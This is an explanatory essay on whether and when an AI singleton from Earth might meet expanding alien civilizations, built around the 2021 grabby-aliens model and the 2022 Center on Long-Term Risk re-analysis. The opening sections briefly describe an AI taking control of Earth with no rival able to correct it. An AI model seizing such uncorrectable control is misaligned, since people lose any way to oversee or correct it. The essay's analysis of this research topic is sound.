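# Future contact between an AI from Earth and expanding alien civilizations

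## An AI without rivals on Earth, and the rivals it might meet later

A singleton is a single agent that controls what happens on Earth and has no rival able to resist it. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, applied the word to any world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, which could include a world government. In discussions of artificial intelligence, the word usually means one AI system that has outgrown every competitor. Such a system would have no equal on Earth, but alien civilizations may exist, and some may be expanding through space. If the AI also expanded, as it might, it could eventually meet one of them. Predicting when they would meet and what they would do requires cosmology, statistical models of how often intelligent life arises, and the theory of bargaining and war.

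### The puzzle of the lone AI

Research on conflict between AI systems usually assumes that there are several powerful ones. *The polarity problem draft*, an essay that compares worlds with one superintelligent AI and worlds with many, lists among the dangers of having many a long and fruitless war in which humanity could be a civilian casualty. A world with one AI has a different danger, because nothing can correct that AI if its goals are bad. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) describes the resulting strategy for people who expect a singleton, which is to learn how to give the system the right goals and build it before somebody careless does. That plan ends when the AI takes control, so it seems to give no reason to care whether a singleton is good at avoiding wars.

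A singleton lacks rivals only for as long as nobody else can reach it. Bostrom's definition requires a singleton to be able to prevent threats to its supremacy, including external ones. He also allowed that many singletons could exist in the universe at once, provided they were too far apart to affect one another. Whether an AI is a singleton therefore depends on its distance from other powers. It could be one for a billion years and then stop being one because another spacefaring power had arrived at the edge of its territory, even though nothing had changed at home.

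The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* draws a practical conclusion from this reply. Humanity may well hand control of the future to an AI, on purpose or by accident, and some features of that AI may then stay fixed, namely its values, the way it makes decisions, and the commitments it has chosen to make. If so, people who design it now could lower the chance that it fights other civilizations later. The paper also raises the objection that the AI would have had hundreds of millions of years to think before any meeting, and a mature civilization hardly needs advice from its distant ancestors. This objection holds if the AI can revise its values and commitments freely and well, because its designers can then leave the problem of aliens to it. But if it cannot, or if it binds itself early, the choices made at the start will still affect how it acts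 when it meets other civilizations.

### Kinds of neighbour and kinds of influence

Not every alien civilization would be a rival. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, distinguish grabby, or expanding, civilizations from quiet ones. A grabby civilization spreads at a steady high speed, visibly changes the space it holds and keeps that space until another grabby civilization displaces it. It might, for example, have filled a hundred thousand galaxies with machines for collecting starlight. A quiet civilization fails to do at least one of these three things. It might broadcast radio signals for ten thousand years and die out, or live around a single star for much longer.

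Most quiet civilizations would be much weaker than an AI that controlled whole galaxies, but some could be powerful. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord 2021) describes how a civilization could expand while staying hidden. In each galaxy it settled, it would delay any activity visible from afar until the light from that activity could no longer get out ahead of the civilization's final frontier. Outsiders would notice nothing until the two sides met. Waiting would waste some starlight, but a patient civilization might accept that loss.

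Civilizations can influence one another in two ways. In causal contact, each side can physically affect the other by signals, trade or force. Two AIs on either side of a frontier could exchange messages, swap a star cluster for a technology, or wreck each other's outposts. Acausal exposure is influence from agents that one can never affect or meet, and it works through each side's reasoning about what the other would do. Suppose an AI cares about something that can happen anywhere, such as the survival of living planets, and suspects that another AI far beyond its reach reasons much as it does but cares about something else. It might then do a little for the other's cause in its own territory, because it thinks the other AI, reasoning similarly, will do the same for it. Neither will learn whether the other did so, because no signal ever passes between them.

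Decision theorists disagree about whether that second kind of reasoning is sound. Acausal exposure can begin as soon as an AI can think about distant agents, but causal contact can't begin until something has crossed the space between them.

### Why contact lies so far off

Galaxies typically lie millions of light-years apart, and nothing travels faster than light. The Virgo cluster, the nearest cluster of galaxies, is about 50 million light-years away, so a fleet that averaged half the speed of light would need about 100 million years to get there. Expanding rivals are probably much farther away than Virgo, and Hanson and colleagues estimate that a meeting is some 200 million to 2 billion years away.

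A civilization's frontier could keep advancing at the same speed, even though the expansion of space slows a coasting ship relative to the galaxies it passes. Hanson and colleagues compare a spreading civilization to a plane under power rather than a thrown object, because it stops at local resources, develops them, and launches again at full speed.

The expansion of the universe limits how far an AI from Earth can ever travel. Distances between groups of galaxies are growing, and on the standard cosmological model they will eventually double every 12 billion years. Light sent from Earth today will travel forever, but it will pass fewer and fewer galaxies over time because the ones ahead of it keep receding. Ord calculates that it will never reach any galaxy now more than 16.5 billion light-years away. The sphere of that radius around Earth is the affectable universe, the region that something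 leaving now at up to light speed could ever reach.

The Center on Long-Term Risk gives its size as around 4.5% of the volume of the observable universe, which is the region whose light has had time to arrive here. Ord's figures bear this out. His observable universe has a radius of 46.4 billion light-years, and volumes go as the cube of the radius:

(16.5 / 46.4)³ ≈ 0.045

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Center on Long-Term Risk relies on Ord's paper for its account of these regions. *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) provides a better check. It places the same boundary at a redshift of about 1.8, as Ord does (redshift measures how much the expansion of space has stretched a galaxy's light). Most of the galaxies in the Hubble Deep Field photographs are already beyond this boundary.

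An AI from Earth can see more than twenty times as much of the universe as it could ever visit. Ord estimates that it could reach about 20 billion galaxies if it traveled at the speed of light. At lower speeds, the radius it could reach shrinks in proportion to speed, and the volume shrinks with the cube of speed. At half the speed of light, the AI could reach an eighth of those galaxies, and at a tenth of the speed of light, a thousandth.

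Delay matters much less than speed. About three galaxies become unreachable every year, but the reachable volume would take 50 million years to shrink by 1%. Waiting a billion years would shrink it by about a fifth. After roughly 150 billion years, only the Local Group would still be reachable, the 55 or so galaxies that gravity holds together with the Milky Way. It is therefore worth an AI's time to prepare before it sets out if preparation makes its ships even slightly faster or its plans slightly safer.

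The AI could meet civilizations from beyond the affectable universe, because they would be expanding too. A civilization that begins expanding today from 25 billion light-years away could never reach Earth, but its frontier could meet Earth's somewhere in between. Ord puts the limit for civilizations starting now at twice the affectable radius, or 33 billion light-years, which encloses eight times the volume. Civilizations that started earlier could come from even farther away.

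### Reading a diagram of two cones

Diagrams of such meetings usually plot conformal time against comoving distance. Comoving distance factors out the expansion of space, so galaxies stay in roughly the same place on the diagram. Conformal time is measured by the comoving distance that light covers, so light always follows a straight line. An expanding civilization appears as a cone that opens upward from its place and date of origin, and the cone is narrower if the civilization spreads more slowly. Two civilizations meet where their cones first touch.

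If two civilizations 2 billion light-years apart both start expanding today at half the speed of light, their frontiers meet halfway after 2 billion conformal years, or a little over 2 billion ordinary years. Light that left the rival's first visible works at the start reaches the approaching frontier after about 1.33 billion conformal years, which gives about 670 million conformal years' notice. If both sides expand at 90% of the speed of light instead, they meet after about 1.1 billion conformal years, with less than 60 million conformal years' notice.

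Conformal time also fits the infinite future into a finite stretch at the top of the diagram, with about 16.5 billion conformal years left, so cones that have not touched by the top edge never will.

That edge depends on dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion. Ord assumes, as the standard model does, that its density stays constant. But as *ΛCDM* (2025) recounts, there is now evidence at three to four standard deviations that dark energy varies. It comes from combining other data with results from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), a survey that has mapped more than 20 million galaxies. Gialamas, Hütsi and colleagues (2025), in *Quintessence and phantoms in light of DESI 2025*, conclude that dark energy is probably decaying, and one model they fit to the data favours a future in which the universe may eventually collapse. However, Macpherson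 and Valogiannis (2026), in *On the potential for inhomogeneities to mimic an evolving dark energy*, simulated a universe that is well described on average by constant dark energy and placed 20 imaginary observers in it. One of them inferred values consistent with DESI's simply because matter is unevenly spread.

The 4.5% figure therefore depends on the standard model and could change a lot. If the acceleration of cosmic expansion faded permanently, there might be no finite limit on how far a civilization could reach, and Ord points out that an expanding civilization would then eventually meet others on every side. The prospects for meetings within the next one or two billion years depend much less on how dark energy behaves, because the predictions of the competing accounts differ little over that period.

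### Whether the AI expands at all

Contact requires the AI or the aliens to expand. Hanson and colleagues argue from natural selection that expansion is likely, because on Earth, species and cultures that moved into empty territory left more successors, whatever their individual members wanted. That argument applies best to many competing groups. Hanson and colleagues acknowledge that local halts rarely stop a spread "without wide coordination", and an AI without rivals is about as widely coordinated as anything could be, so the argument is weak in its case. The Center on Long-Term Risk makes a better argument, which is that matter and energy are useful for almost any goal, so agents with very different aims would all have reason to collect more. But an AI might have a modest goal that one solar system satisfies, or its designers might have forbidden it to leave. It might also fear its own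 colonies, whose values could drift over billions of years until they became rivals. The engineering may also fail, since a ship between galaxies has to keep working for millions of years and then slow down at the far end. Nobody has measured the probability of any of these, and every estimate of contact at a frontier assumes that the AI expands.

An AI that stays home could still encounter aliens, because a civilization that starts expanding today from within the affectable universe could in principle come here. The AI would then face that civilization with the resources of a single star.

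## The 2021 grabby-civilization model and its meeting times

The estimate that a meeting is about 200 million to 2 billion years away comes from a statistical model that Robin Hanson, Daniel Martin, Calvin McCarter and Jonathan Paulson published in 2021. Nobody has found an alien civilization, so Hanson and his colleagues based the model on when humans appeared, the timing of evolution on Earth, and the absence of visible alien territory in the sky.

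### Why humans look early

The universe is 13.8 billion years old, which is young compared with the lifetimes of most stars. The Sun will last about 10 billion years, but 95% of stars will last longer, some roughly two thousand times as long. Grabby Aliens, the project's website, puts the average star's lifetime at more than five trillion years. If planets around long-lived stars can support life, most of the time in which intelligence could evolve is still to come.

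Long-lived planets have a further advantage if intelligence depends on several improbable transitions, as the physicist Brandon Carter proposed in 1983. A hard step is an evolutionary transition so unlikely that it would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. Suppose that life on a planet must pass n hard steps in order, and that step i takes aᵢ years on average. If the planet stays habitable for a time T much shorter than any of these averages, the chance of passing all n steps is approximately

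P ≈ Tⁿ / (n! × a₁ × a₂ × … × aₙ)

The chance that a planet produces intelligent life therefore rises as the nth power of time, where n is the number of hard steps. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long is about a million times as likely to produce intelligent life, provided the chance is still small. Cancer researchers have used the same mathematics since 1953, because a human cell typically needs six or seven rare mutations before it turns cancerous.

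Hanson and colleagues combined this power law with estimates of when stars form and how long their planets last to calculate what share of all advanced life would have appeared by today. If some planets stay habitable for more than a trillion years, that share is below 1% under nearly all their other assumptions. Even if no planet stays habitable for longer than 10 billion years, humans would be within the first 10.6%, assuming six hard steps.

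They explain this by proposing a deadline. If grabby civilizations will soon fill the universe, any species that evolves in unoccupied space has to do so before they arrive. Most of the later civilizations that the power law predicts will never appear, so humans are less unusual among those that do.

### Three parameters and the facts that fix them

In the model, grabby civilizations start at random places and all spread at the same speed, s. None can start inside territory another already holds. In any empty region about the size of a galaxy, the chance that one has started by time t after the Big Bang is (t/k)ⁿ. The constant k sets how late they tend to start, and the power n sets how closely their starting dates cluster.

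Hanson and colleagues estimate n from Earth's history. If life completes several hard steps before its planet stops being habitable, the steps will on average be evenly spaced, however much they differ in difficulty, and the habitable time left after the last step will on average equal the gap between steps. Earth has about 5.4 billion habitable years in total, with about 1.1 billion left. With e hard steps there are e + 1 equal intervals, so 5.4/(e + 1) = 1.1, and e is about 3.9. But life appeared only about 0.4 billion years after Earth became habitable, and using that interval instead gives 12.5. Hanson and colleagues take 6 as a cautious middle value for n and treat 3 to 12 as plausible. Carter at first proposed only one or two hard steps and later argued for more in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007).

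The model estimates k from humanity's date. Hanson and colleagues assume that Earth has some chance of producing a grabby civilization within about ten million years and that its place and time are not unusual for such an event. Today's date is then roughly a random draw from the dates at which grabby civilizations start, even if humans never expand. They compare this to someone on a strange planet who judges from how things bounce that a person could jump 1.3 metres there, and so learns something about the planet's gravity without jumping. Tristan Cook, who wrote the Center on Long-Term Risk's re-analysis of the model, disputes part of this reasoning, and Hanson defends it in *Cook's Critique of Our Earliness Argument* on his blog, Overcoming Bias.

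Hanson and colleagues infer the expansion speed, s, from the fact that we see no alien civilizations in the sky. Consider a civilization that starts a billion light-years from Earth and spreads at a tenth of the speed of light. Its light reaches Earth after a billion years and its ships after ten billion, so it would be visible from Earth for nine billion years before it arrived. At 0.8 times the speed of light, that period shrinks to 250 million years. Fast civilizations are therefore rarely visible, because usually either their light has not yet reached Earth or they have already arrived and no observers evolve here. Slow civilizations would be easy to see, and their territories would typically look much larger than the full moon. Hanson and colleagues find speeds below about a third of the speed of light very hard to reconcile with the absence of visible civilizations, and conclude that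 grabby civilizations spread at more than half the speed of light.

Much of this design comes from the physicist S. Jay Olson. In Olson (2015), *On the visible size and geometry of aggressively expanding civilizations*, civilizations already start at random points and spread as spheres at one constant speed. The share of space still empty at a given time is e⁻ˣ, where x is the average number of civilizations that could have reached a given point by then. Olson set how often civilizations start by assuming how early or late humanity arrived relative to comparable civilizations. *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations* (Olson 2018) worked through 81 versions of the model and found that if civilizations spread at 0.9 times the speed of light, the expected number visible from Earth is below one, however far astronomers look.

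Hanson and colleagues kept this framework but replaced Olson's appearance rate with the hard-steps power law. Olson had counted only Earth-like planets between 4.5 and 6 billion years old. Under that restriction, humans appear only slightly earlier than average, even if no civilization ever expands. Humans therefore seem much earlier than expected only if the model includes hard steps and long-lived planets.

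### When two frontiers meet

Suppose an AI from Earth starts expanding at time t₀ and a rival a distance d away starts at t₁. Both frontiers advance at speed v. By time t the AI's frontier has covered v(t − t₀) and the rival's has covered v(t − t₁). They touch when these distances add up to d:

v(t − t₀) + v(t − t₁) = d

t(meet) = (d/v + t₀ + t₁) / 2

Hanson and colleagues obtain the same meeting time by averaging two dates: t₀ and t₁ + d/v, when the rival's frontier would reach the AI's starting point if nothing stopped it. The formula applies only if the two starting dates differ by less than d/v. Otherwise the older civilization reaches the younger one's home before the younger one can start.

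The AI's outermost ships first see the rival when they run into the earliest light from its territory. That light left at t₁ and travels at c, the speed of light:

v(t − t₀) + c(t − t₁) = d

t(see) = (d + v·t₀ + c·t₁) / (v + c)

If an AI from Earth and an alien civilization 1 billion light-years away both start expanding now at 0.8c, their frontiers meet after 1/1.6 = 0.625 billion years. The AI's ships first see the aliens' expansion after 1/1.8 = 0.556 billion years, which gives them about 69 million years of warning. Earth gets no warning, because light from the start of that expansion takes 1 billion years to reach it and so arrives 375 million years after the frontiers meet.

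A rival with a head start arrives sooner. If it began expanding 500 million years before the AI, the frontiers meet 375 million years after the AI sets out, and the AI has about 97 million years of warning.

All these figures are in the model's coordinates, comoving distance and conformal time. For events that begin today, conformal time differs little from ordinary time (625 million conformal years are about 640 million ordinary years), but over the whole history of the universe the difference is large. Hanson and colleagues approximate cosmic expansion with a formula in which ordinary time grows as the cube of model time, so a power of 6 in ordinary time becomes a power of 18 in model time. Another exponent fits the first 20 billion years of expansion better, but they set it aside because it tends to give more extreme results. Its main effect is similar to raising n, which brings meetings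 closer.

### What the simulations found

An expanding AI could have many neighbours, and it will first meet the one whose frontier reaches its own soonest. To find out how long that takes, Hanson and colleagues scattered 100 million possible starting points through a simulated volume of space and time. They deleted every point that an earlier civilization would already have reached and applied the meeting formula to the rest.

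"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Quietness, Then Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" estimates that grabby civilizations already hold 40–50% of the universe's volume and that each will eventually control between about 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. The average galaxy in the paper's count has about 100 million stars, a thousandth as many as the Milky Way, so 100,000 of them hold as many stars as a hundred Milky Ways. Thirty million galaxies are about 0.15% of the 20 billion that Ord estimates an AI could reach at the speed of light. If the model is right, neighbouring civilizations will stop an AI from Earth from spreading long before the expansion of the universe does.

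The range of 200 million to 2 billion years for the first meeting summarises many runs. Hanson and colleagues give exact figures for two scenarios:

| Scenario | A quarter of civilizations have met a neighbour within | Three quarters have met one within | Middle half of starting dates, after the Big Bang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed 0.5c, n = 6 | 0.488 billion years | 2.226 billion years | 15.25–21.24 billion years |
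| Speed 0.75c, n = 12 | 0.188 billion years | 0.882 billion years | 13.46–16.02 billion years |

The waits in the bottom row are shorter mainly because n is higher. When n is high, civilizations start at nearly the same time and close together, so they soon meet. Speed has little effect on the wait. If every civilization spreads half as fast, they are half as far apart in the model, so d/v stays the same. Speed does affect how much space each civilization gets and how much warning it has.

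An AI from Earth would probably wait longer than the table suggests, because the table covers every simulated civilization, including those that can already see a neighbour when they start. At 0.5c, more than three quarters of them can. Humans see none, and civilizations with no visible neighbour generally wait longer. Earth would also be an early starter. Its date of 13.8 billion years is earlier than the middle half of starting dates in one scenario and near the beginning of that range in the other. Early starters tend to get the largest territories. However, Hanson and colleagues warn that their power law is least accurate if humans are among the first, so the estimates of the longest waits are also the least reliable.

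The model does not specify what happens after civilizations meet. They might fight over territory or keep a peaceful border. The diagrams show each frontier stopping where it touches another, but this is only for illustration and for estimating final volumes. A later conquest would change how many galaxies each civilization holds, but not the meeting times.

The model also limits how many quiet civilizations there can be. Suppose there are R quiet civilizations for every grabby one. At n = 6, R would have to exceed ten thousand for us to expect even one other civilization to have ever existed in the Milky Way. It would have to exceed ten million for one to be active here now, if such civilizations last a million years. A quiet civilization's chance of becoming grabby is 1/R, so a galaxy with many quiet civilizations would suggest that Earth's own chance of expanding is low. The astronomer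 David Kipping credited Hanson with predicting that humanity has a one in 10,000 chance. Overcoming Bias' *Kipping on Grabby Aliens* corrects this, explaining that the 2021 paper works out the consequences of many values without endorsing any of them.

### Planets around small stars

Humans look less early if small, long-lived stars rarely have habitable planets. Planets around these stars often keep one face permanently towards their star, suffer violent flares and may lose their atmospheres early. Hanson and colleagues reply that humans would still look early even if small stars were much worse hosts than the Sun, unless such stars were ruled out almost entirely. They add that these objections assume life must follow a path like Earth's. Many planets seem to be covered by oceans, where most of these problems would hardly matter.

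The Sun is evidence on the other side. *Multiverse Predictions for Habitability* (2019) notes that hard steps make observers unlikely to orbit a yellow star like the Sun, unless planets that always show one face to their star are uninhabitable. An alien deadline only partly answers this, because it removes the advantage that small stars get from lasting so long, but they still greatly outnumber stars like the Sun. If small stars were good hosts for life, most civilizations that arose before the deadline would probably orbit one.

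The Sun's age also counts against high values of n. Hanson and colleagues calculate that if planets can stay habitable for more than about 20 billion years and n is above about 4, fewer than roughly 10% of the civilizations that have arisen by now should have a star as young as the Sun. They suggest that n may be fairly low, or that life passed some of its hard steps around an older star and then travelled here.

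If small stars are excluded, humans at n = 6 would still be somewhat early, perhaps in the first tenth. That would be a mild coincidence and much weaker evidence for a deadline than a rank below 1%.

### Whether there were any hard steps

*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) challenges the biology behind the power law. The usual candidates for hard steps are the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and humans. Consistent with the hard-steps model, each seems to have happened only once, and they are spread fairly evenly through Earth's history, about 840 million years apart on average.

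Mills and colleagues argue that an event can look unique without being improbable. Other lineages may have made the same transition and then died out without trace. Their example is *Paulinella*, an amoeba that took in photosynthetic bacteria roughly a hundred million years ago, about a billion years after the ancestors of plants did. It has only three known photosynthetic species. If these had lived and died out in the distant past, nobody today would know that the transition had happened twice. Alternatively, the first lineage to succeed may have taken all the available niches and prevented others from making the transition.

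Low oxygen may also explain why humans arrived so late in Earth's habitable life. People need at least 53–59% of today's oxygen level, and open fires need about 88%. The atmosphere did not reliably reach these levels until some 400 million years ago, when 91% of Earth's history had passed. On this view, humans evolved fairly soon after there was enough oxygen.

If everything before that rise in oxygen was unavoidable delay, Earth's window for intelligence to evolve is about 1.5 billion years long, of which 1.1 billion remain. The same calculation that gave 3.9 hard steps then gives an n of about 0.4.

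Mills and colleagues do not claim to have refuted hard steps. They accept that if the rise of oxygen was a fluke, it would count as a geological hard step, and a version of the model would survive. In *Life Without Hard Steps?* on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replies that three to nine hard steps explain most of the main facts of Earth's history reasonably well, and that fewer would also work if delays used up part of the time. He therefore defends the model's form but leaves room for a much lower n.

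The earliness argument holds if there were even one or two hard steps, because planets that stay habitable for trillions of years would then produce most of the universe's intelligent life, and humans would still look very early. If there were none, intelligence would appear on each suitable planet after a few billion years, however long its star lasted. Humans would then arrive at a fairly ordinary time, and the main argument for a deadline would fail. Telescopes may help settle this, because if there were no hard steps, Mills and colleagues expect oxygen-rich atmospheres to be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough.

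The model also assumes that the number of hard steps is the same everywhere, an assumption Kipping has criticised. The reply in a post on Overcoming Bias is that possible paths to intelligence differ so much in difficulty that one number of steps is probably far more common than any other.

Grabby civilizations could exist even if there were no hard steps. In *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, Kipping (2026) built a simpler model in which expanding civilizations, or self-copying probes, start at a constant rate per galaxy from a chosen date. If they spread at a tenth of the speed of light and could start from 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, half the universe would be full by now even if only one galaxy in a million had ever produced one. Near the speed of light, one galaxy in a billion would be enough.

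In that near-light-speed case, each civilization would hold half a billion galaxies or more on average, far above the range that Hanson and colleagues give, because without the power law a few early starters have billions of years to spread before anyone else appears. So expanders could be very rare and still matter. But Kipping gives no meeting times, because his model leaves out the ageing of stars and the decline in star formation, which would matter in the far future. Contact remains possible despite doubts about hard steps, but those doubts remove much of the reason to expect it within 2 billion years.

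### One speed for everyone

Hanson and colleagues assume that every civilization expands at the same speed. They argue that competition would push each one towards the fastest practical expansion, and that space is much the same everywhere on large scales. Olson expected advanced civilizations to reach similar technological limits. The argument from competition is again weak for a singleton, which could expand as slowly as it liked.

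*The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of ways to detect alien technology, points out that a frontier's speed also depends on how long ships stop to gather resources. Olson assumed stops of a thousand to ten thousand years between journeys lasting millions of years. At 0.9c, a journey of 3 million light-years takes about 3.3 million years, so a stop of ten thousand years barely lowers the average speed. A stop of a million years would cut it to about 0.7c.

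If two civilizations a distance d apart start expanding at the same time, at speeds v₀ and v₁, their frontiers meet after d/(v₀ + v₁). An AI at 0.8c and a rival at 0.4c, a billion light-years apart, would meet after 833 million years, compared with 625 million if both expanded at 0.8c. The AI would then hold two thirds of the line between them. A fast civilization also fills far more space than a slow one, since volume grows as the cube of speed, so the neighbour an AI meets is more likely to be fast. Assuming a single speed therefore seems tolerable for estimating meeting times, but it leaves out large differences in how much space each side holds when they meet.

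### Frontiers that are hard to see

The estimate of speed assumes that astronomers would recognise alien territory. Ivliev (2026) argues in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* that they might not. He expects advanced civilizations to expand through small, AI-run probes that use little energy and limit their own copying. These civilizations would expand to keep backups of life and knowledge, which doesn't require enclosing stars or filling galaxies with machinery. If he is right, an empty-looking sky is weaker evidence that nobody is expanding.

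Ivliev's paper makes a conceptual argument with rough estimates, mainly about the Milky Way. Some of the civilizations he describes would not be grabby, because scattered dormant probes do not control a volume of space or keep others out. His proposal affects the model mainly if civilizations can firmly control whole galaxies while leaving them looking almost natural.

Hanson and colleagues allow for alien territory that looks only slightly different from empty space. In that case they can no longer infer from the sky that civilizations expand fast, but the rest of the model still works as long as humans would notice being inside such territory. Astronomers could then search the sky for faint circular borders. The estimate of when frontiers meet would change little, because expansion speed barely affects the wait. But if a rival's territory looked natural, the AI could lose all its warning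 of the rival's approach, which is 69 million years in the example at 0.8c.

The model would have a more serious problem if humans could be living inside alien territory without knowing it. Today's date would then no longer show when civilizations arise in empty space, leaving no data to fix the value of k. Ivliev himself thinks this unlikely. Quiet probes would take so few resources that an old civilization within reach should have left some in or near the Solar System, so the lack of any known artefact suggests that none has come. But few people have looked for small, inactive objects on the Moon or among the asteroids, so this evidence is still weak.

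## The 2022 re-analysis and how sure contact is

Hanson and colleagues estimated when an AI from Earth would meet an alien neighbour, assuming that expanding aliens explain why humans appeared so early. In 2022 Tristan Cook rebuilt their model for the Center on Long-Term Risk to estimate how likely such neighbours are to exist at all. He found that the answer depends mostly on how people should reason from their own existence. Under one common rule, it is almost certain that there are expanding civilizations within reach of Earth, while under another, applied to the same astronomy, it is about 85% likely that there are none.

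### What the new model adds

Cook's model has eight parameters, compared with three in the 2021 model. He kept hard steps, which a planet can keep attempting, and added try-once steps and delay steps. A planet gets only one chance at a try-once step, such as forming with a large moon (if intelligent life needs one). Delay steps take time but nearly always succeed. Cook lets them last between 100 million and 4.5 billion years in total, so the model can cover the possibility, argued by Mills and colleagues, that low oxygen held evolution back for much of its history.

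The other parameters in the Center on Long-Term Risk model are the number and difficulty of the hard steps, the longest time any planet stays habitable (from 5 billion to 20 trillion years), how hostile the early universe was, how fast civilizations expand, and what share of civilizations at humanity's stage go on to expand. Cook gave each parameter a wide range of values and a prior, meaning the probability of each value before considering the evidence. For the number of hard steps he tried three priors, which he called bullish, balanced and bearish about how common life is. Under the balanced prior, a region the size of the observable universe has a roughly even chance of producing, on average, less than one civilization like ours in all of time.

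Cook then updated these priors on when humanity appeared, how long Earth has been habitable (about 4.5 billion years) and will remain so (about 1 billion more), and the absence of any visible expanding civilization. For readers who doubt that astronomers would recognise such a civilization, he repeated the calculation using only the weaker observation that Earth is not inside alien territory.

### Three ways to count

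Suppose there are two possible universes, equally likely before any evidence. Call a civilization "like ours" if it appeared at about the present date and sees no aliens.

| | Sparse universe | Crowded universe |
|---|---|---|
| All civilizations | 10 | 1,000 |
| Civilizations like ours | 5 | 100 |
| Territory each one could settle | 10 units | 1 unit |

Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), our existence is evidence for a hypothesis in proportion to how many observers like us it implies. The crowded universe has 20 times as many civilizations like ours, so its probability rises from 50% to about 95%.

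Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), one reasons as if drawn at random from a chosen class of actual observers, called the reference class. If that class is every civilization that has not yet expanded, a random member has a 50% chance of being like ours in the sparse universe and a 10% chance in the crowded one. The odds are now 5 to 1 in favour of the sparse universe, a probability of about 83%.

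Anthropic decision theory, which Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2011, leaves both probabilities at 50% and instead addresses how to act. If many civilizations reason identically, each one effectively chooses for all of them. A total utilitarian wants the largest possible sum of wellbeing, and so multiplies the number of copies choosing by the territory each could affect. This gives 5 × 10 = 50 for the sparse universe and 100 × 1 = 100 for the crowded one, so a total utilitarian should act as if the crowded universe were twice as likely. An average utilitarian cares about wellbeing per individual, and so divides these figures by the total territory settled. If every civilization expands, that total is 100 units in the sparse universe and 1,000 in the crowded one. The weights become 50/100 = 0.5 and 100/1,000 = 0.1, and the odds are again 5 to 1 in favour of the sparse universe.

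The Center on Long-Term Risk paper applies the same reasoning to its simulated universes. Each universe's prior probability is multiplied by one of these weights:

SIA: L

SSA: L / A

Anthropic decision theory, total utilitarian: f × L × V

Anthropic decision theory, average utilitarian: f × L × V / S

L is the number of civilizations like ours, A is the number of all civilizations that have not yet expanded, and f is the share that go on to expand. V is the territory that expanders from Earth would get, and S is the share of the universe that expanders eventually fill.

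### How far apart the answers are

These are the Center on Long-Term Risk's probabilities that we are alone in the observable universe, given that no expanding civilization is visible. In the decision theory rows, the percentages describe how to bet rather than what to believe.

| Method | Bullish prior | Balanced prior | Bearish prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIA | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
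| Decision theory, total utilitarian | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| SSA | 64% | 85% | 92% |
| Decision theory, average utilitarian | 70% | 89% | 94% |

The choice of prior makes no practical difference to the top two rows and a moderate difference to the others. Widening the SSA reference class to include everyone in expanded civilizations barely changes the SSA results.

The bets also depend on what contact would be like. In one of Cook's toy models, expanding civilizations may all fight over everything within reach. If such a war is likely enough, a total utilitarian should act as if there were no neighbours, because war destroys much of what is at stake in universes with neighbours. In another model, an average utilitarian who expects very profitable trade with aliens should act as if they exist.

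### Why SSA points to an empty universe

SSA reaches its answer mainly by favouring universes in which planets around long-lived stars cannot support life, because humans are then fairly typical even without an alien deadline. In one test in the Center on Long-Term Risk paper, Cook assigned a prior probability of only 0.3% to no planet staying habitable for more than 10 billion years. SSA raised this to 55%, and the probability of being alone was still 58%. In another test, he assumed that some planets stay habitable for at least 30 billion years. The probability of being alone was then 59% given that no expanding civilization is visible, and 40% given only that Earth is not inside one. Cook concludes in his summary that anyone certain that such planets can support advanced life should think neighbours most likely, but these figures are closer to even odds.

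Cook also argues that Hanson and colleagues switch reference classes. When they estimate the number of hard steps from Earth's remaining habitable time, they treat humanity as typical of civilizations on planets that last about as long as Earth. They then call humanity early compared with all civilizations, including those on planets that last trillions of years.

If the reference class is planets like Earth, several hard steps fit the evidence well. Humans are not especially early in that class, because star formation is dying out and all life on such planets will appear within about the next 50 billion years. If the reference class is all planets, and some last very long, a single hard step fits the evidence best. Each further step would concentrate life more heavily on the long-lived planets, and humans do not live on one. The earliness puzzle arises only if there are both several hard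 steps and long-lived planets, and Cook says neither reference class supports the two together.

After Hanson defended the argument, Cook accepted that there are other reasons to expect several hard steps, such as how difficult particular evolutionary transitions look, and that his prior was naive because it left them out. He did not withdraw his objection about reference classes.

Cook argues that the alien deadline removes only part of the advantage of long-lived planets. Suppose planets became habitable 5 billion years after the Big Bang and aliens fill the universe by 20 billion years. A long-lived planet could still have 15 billion years to produce intelligent life, about three times as long as Earth gets. With six hard steps, it would be 3⁶, or 729, times as likely as Earth to succeed. Under SSA, then, the absence of habitable planets around red dwarfs explains humanity's position better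 than a deadline does. The deadline explanation would regain much of its appeal if astronomers found independent evidence that planets around red dwarfs are suitable for life.

### What SIA implies about the sky

SIA gives a very different picture, and its main results take only a few lines to derive. Let x again be the average number of expanding civilizations that could have reached a given point by now, so that a fraction e⁻ˣ of space is still empty. Olson (2020), in *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations*, starts by treating every order of magnitude of x as equally likely, which gives each value a prior weight of 1/x. The number of civilizations like ours is proportional to how often civilizations arise and how much empty space they have to arise in, or x × e⁻ˣ. Multiplying the two leaves

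(1/x) × x × e⁻ˣ = e⁻ˣ

and under this distribution x averages 1. SIA therefore favours universes about as crowded as they can be while still leaving plenty of empty space for civilizations like ours.

Light travels farther than ships, so some civilizations should be visible that have not had time to arrive. If v is the expansion speed as a fraction of the speed of light, their number averages x(1/v³ − 1). The chance of seeing none, averaged over all values of x, works out at v³, so

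P(at least one visible) = 1 − v³

This is 49% at 0.8 times the speed of light and 88% at half the speed of light.

Even a thorough search of the sky that found nothing would not make it likely that humans are alone. Olson's formulas imply that if civilizations expand at 0.8c, they will eventually leave only about 0.6% of the universe untouched. A perfect search with no detections would raise that estimate to about 1.2%.

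### The SIA doomsday argument

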